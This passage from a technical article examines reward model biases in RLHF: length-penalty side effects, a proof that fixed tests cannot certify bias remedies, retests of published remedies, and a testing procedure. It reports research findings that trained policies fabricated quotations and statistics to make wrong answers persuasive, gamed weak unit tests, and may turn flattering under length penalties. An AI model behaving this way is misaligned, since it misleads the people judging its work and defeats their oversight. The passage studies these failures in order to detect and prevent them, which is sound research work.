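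This explains the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy, because removing a caveat doesn't make an answer false. The shorter answers may have left out reasoning that helped a small model reach the right answer. The unchanged MMLU result suggests that the policy still had the knowledge. The penalty was also heavy. At $\lambda = 8$, cutting 34 tokens is worth 2.7 points, enough to cancel out a 94% preference for the longer answer on the Bradley–Terry scale. A lighter penalty might have reduced accuracy less.

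Shorter answers may also be more flattering. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers by eight language models to Reddit posts asking whether the poster had behaved badly. They used only posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for differences between models and prompts. A length penalty could therefore encourage flattery, although the training runs showed no significant increase in it.

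### Why a fixed test can't certify a remedy

A larger or more varied set of test pairs might not reveal these side effects. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from a fixed collection of answers can always distinguish removing a bias from moving it elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in the collection.

The proof uses a simple setting in which the features of a policy's answers follow bell curves and the reward is a weighted sum of those features. Let $w_L$ be the weight on length, and suppose a remedy removes it completely. From the formula for the optimised policy, the average of any other feature $f$ then changes by

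$$\Delta_f = -\frac{w_L}{\beta}\,\operatorname{Cov}(f, \text{length})$$

where the covariance describes how $f$ varies with length across the starting policy's answers. The test collection does not appear in this formula. If the reward model originally favoured length, four starting policies can therefore have four different outcomes:

| In the starting policy, longer answers are | After the remedy, correctness | After the remedy, confidence |
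|---|---|---|
| Less correct, equally confident | Rises | Stays the same |
| Less correct, less confident | Rises | Rises |
| More correct, less confident | Falls | Rises |
| More correct, equally confident | Falls | Stays the same |

Every row has the same reward model, remedy and test answers, so any test score is also the same. The row where correctness falls and confidence rises shows the same pattern as the length-penalty experiment.

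The theorem assumes a single exchange between user and model, training that reaches the exact optimum, and bounded rewards and features. It also assumes that the features aren't redundant and that each can vary while the others stay fixed. Text satisfies this last assumption only roughly, since a very short answer can't contain many headings.

The result shows that misleading cases exist, but good test scores could still go with good outcomes most of the time. The four cases differ only in their starting policy, so a developer who always uses the same one could learn from experience how test scores relate to results. Even then, the developer couldn't detect a change in the scale of the scores from accuracy.

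#### Measuring the optimised answers instead

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a different test is sufficient. The tester optimises one policy against the original reward and another against the corrected one, samples answers from both, and compares their correctness and style. These measurements distinguish the four outcomes almost by definition. The test is difficult in practice because it requires a reliable measure of correctness and a list of the style features that might change. It can detect style changes only in the listed features.

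A retest of two published remedies for length bias used best-of-N on five reward models. One remedy, a 2025 method called post-hoc reward calibration, estimates how scores vary with length and subtracts the trend. On AlpacaEval prompts, it cut the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But those figures pool answers to different prompts, whereas best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four newer reward models penalised length after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before.

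The selected answers won less often on AlpacaEval than without a remedy in two cases and more often in two others, and in one case accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points. The other remedy, which removes a length direction from the reward model's representations, still improved results for four of the five reward models.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on remedies for reward model biases. Five, including the two that Lamparth and colleagues retested, show a fall in true quality in at least one setting. Another twelve report better answers after optimisation but give too little information about other style features to rule out a new bias. The other 13 did not measure the quality of optimised answers, and none of the 30 measured confidence in those answers. The survey is stronger evidence that measurements are missing than that the remedies fail, since most of the works that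 measured quality found an improvement.

### When people accept the wrong answers too

Training can make a policy's errors harder for people to see, which makes reading a sample of its answers a less reliable safeguard. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this with two seven-billion-parameter policies. One answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs for difficult coding problems.

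For the reading task, the researchers trained the policy with PPO against two reward models in separate runs. One reward model was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too little human data to train a reward model for programming, so they set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two simplest unit tests for the problem and 0 otherwise. They used two tests because people judging programs in a pilot study wrote about 2.4 simple tests for each program.

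Thirty-five people experienced in careful reading then judged the reading answers and had three minutes for each. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. The judges did not know whether the model had produced an answer before or after training, and they earned more money for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong judgements, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
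|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of more answers after training, although hardly more of the answers were correct. The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the increase comes from how the policy presented its errors.

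The reading policy had learned to support wrong choices with consistent arguments and invented evidence. One answer contained made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the person judging it cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones and wrote slightly more tests, but made more mistakes.

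These models were small, and people had only three minutes to check an argument against a long passage. With more time, they would probably have caught more of the errors. But quick checks like these are common, and a developer relying on them here would have thought that training had worked.

### Where a direct check can replace the reward model

Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a reward that depended only on correctness. The reading policy earned the reward by choosing the right option, and the programming policy earned it by passing all of a problem's unit tests, an average of 34. This time correctness improved, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted increased much less than under the original rewards.

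Basing the reward on an automatic check of the answer removes the incentive to polish a wrong one, because presentation has no effect on the reward. This works for maths problems with a reference answer, programs with thorough tests, and instructions that a short program can verify, such as avoiding a certain letter.

The check has to be thorough, though. The original programming reward also tested correctness, but with only two simple tests, and the policy learned to write programs that passed simple tests. In one example, the trained policy's program passed every test a student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier policy's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its error was easier to spot.

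Training against a check also improves only what the check covers. When the reward depended only on the chosen option, the reading policy's explanations remained unconvincing, and people often said they were unsure. A developer who cares about the explanation needs another way to reward it.

Most advice, summaries and long factual answers can't be checked completely. Developers can check the year of a battle against a reference, but not every claim in a 400-token explanation of Schrödinger's cat. To score such answers, they still need a reward model or a judge with search tools, and they need to test the trained policy.

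### Testing the trained policy

The following procedure combines the recommendations of Lamparth and colleagues with the lessons of the other experiments:

1. **Measure the starting policy.** Choose new prompts whose answers someone can check, including open questions. Record correctness, length, formatting, stated confidence, and how often the policy agrees with a user's false claim. Record the spread of the reward model's scores as well.
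2. **Try best-of-N.** Raise N in steps from 1 to a few hundred. If correctness starts to fall while the reward keeps rising, read the winning answers to see what the reward model is overrating.
3. **Run a short round of reinforcement learning.** If the reward model has had a remedy applied, train one policy with the remedy and one without, using the same settings. Repeat this with a starting policy from another model family if possible.
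4. **Sample from several checkpoints.** The best checkpoint alone can hide a later decline.
5. **Repeat the first measurements and compare.** Judge correctness with references, unit tests or experts who can look things up. A judge model trained on similar preferences may share the reward model's mistakes.

If a remedy reduces the feature it targets but correctness falls, the developer should try it at several lower strengths. An improvement at any of them means the original correction was too strong. If none helps, the feature probably carried useful information about correctness, and the developer should look for another remedy.

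A comparison with more questions can detect smaller changes in accuracy. With 200 questions, a 15-point fall in accuracy like the one on TriviaQA would be clearly larger than sampling error. Detecting a 3-point fall takes about 2,000 questions if the two sets of results are independent, and usually fewer if both policies answer the same questions.
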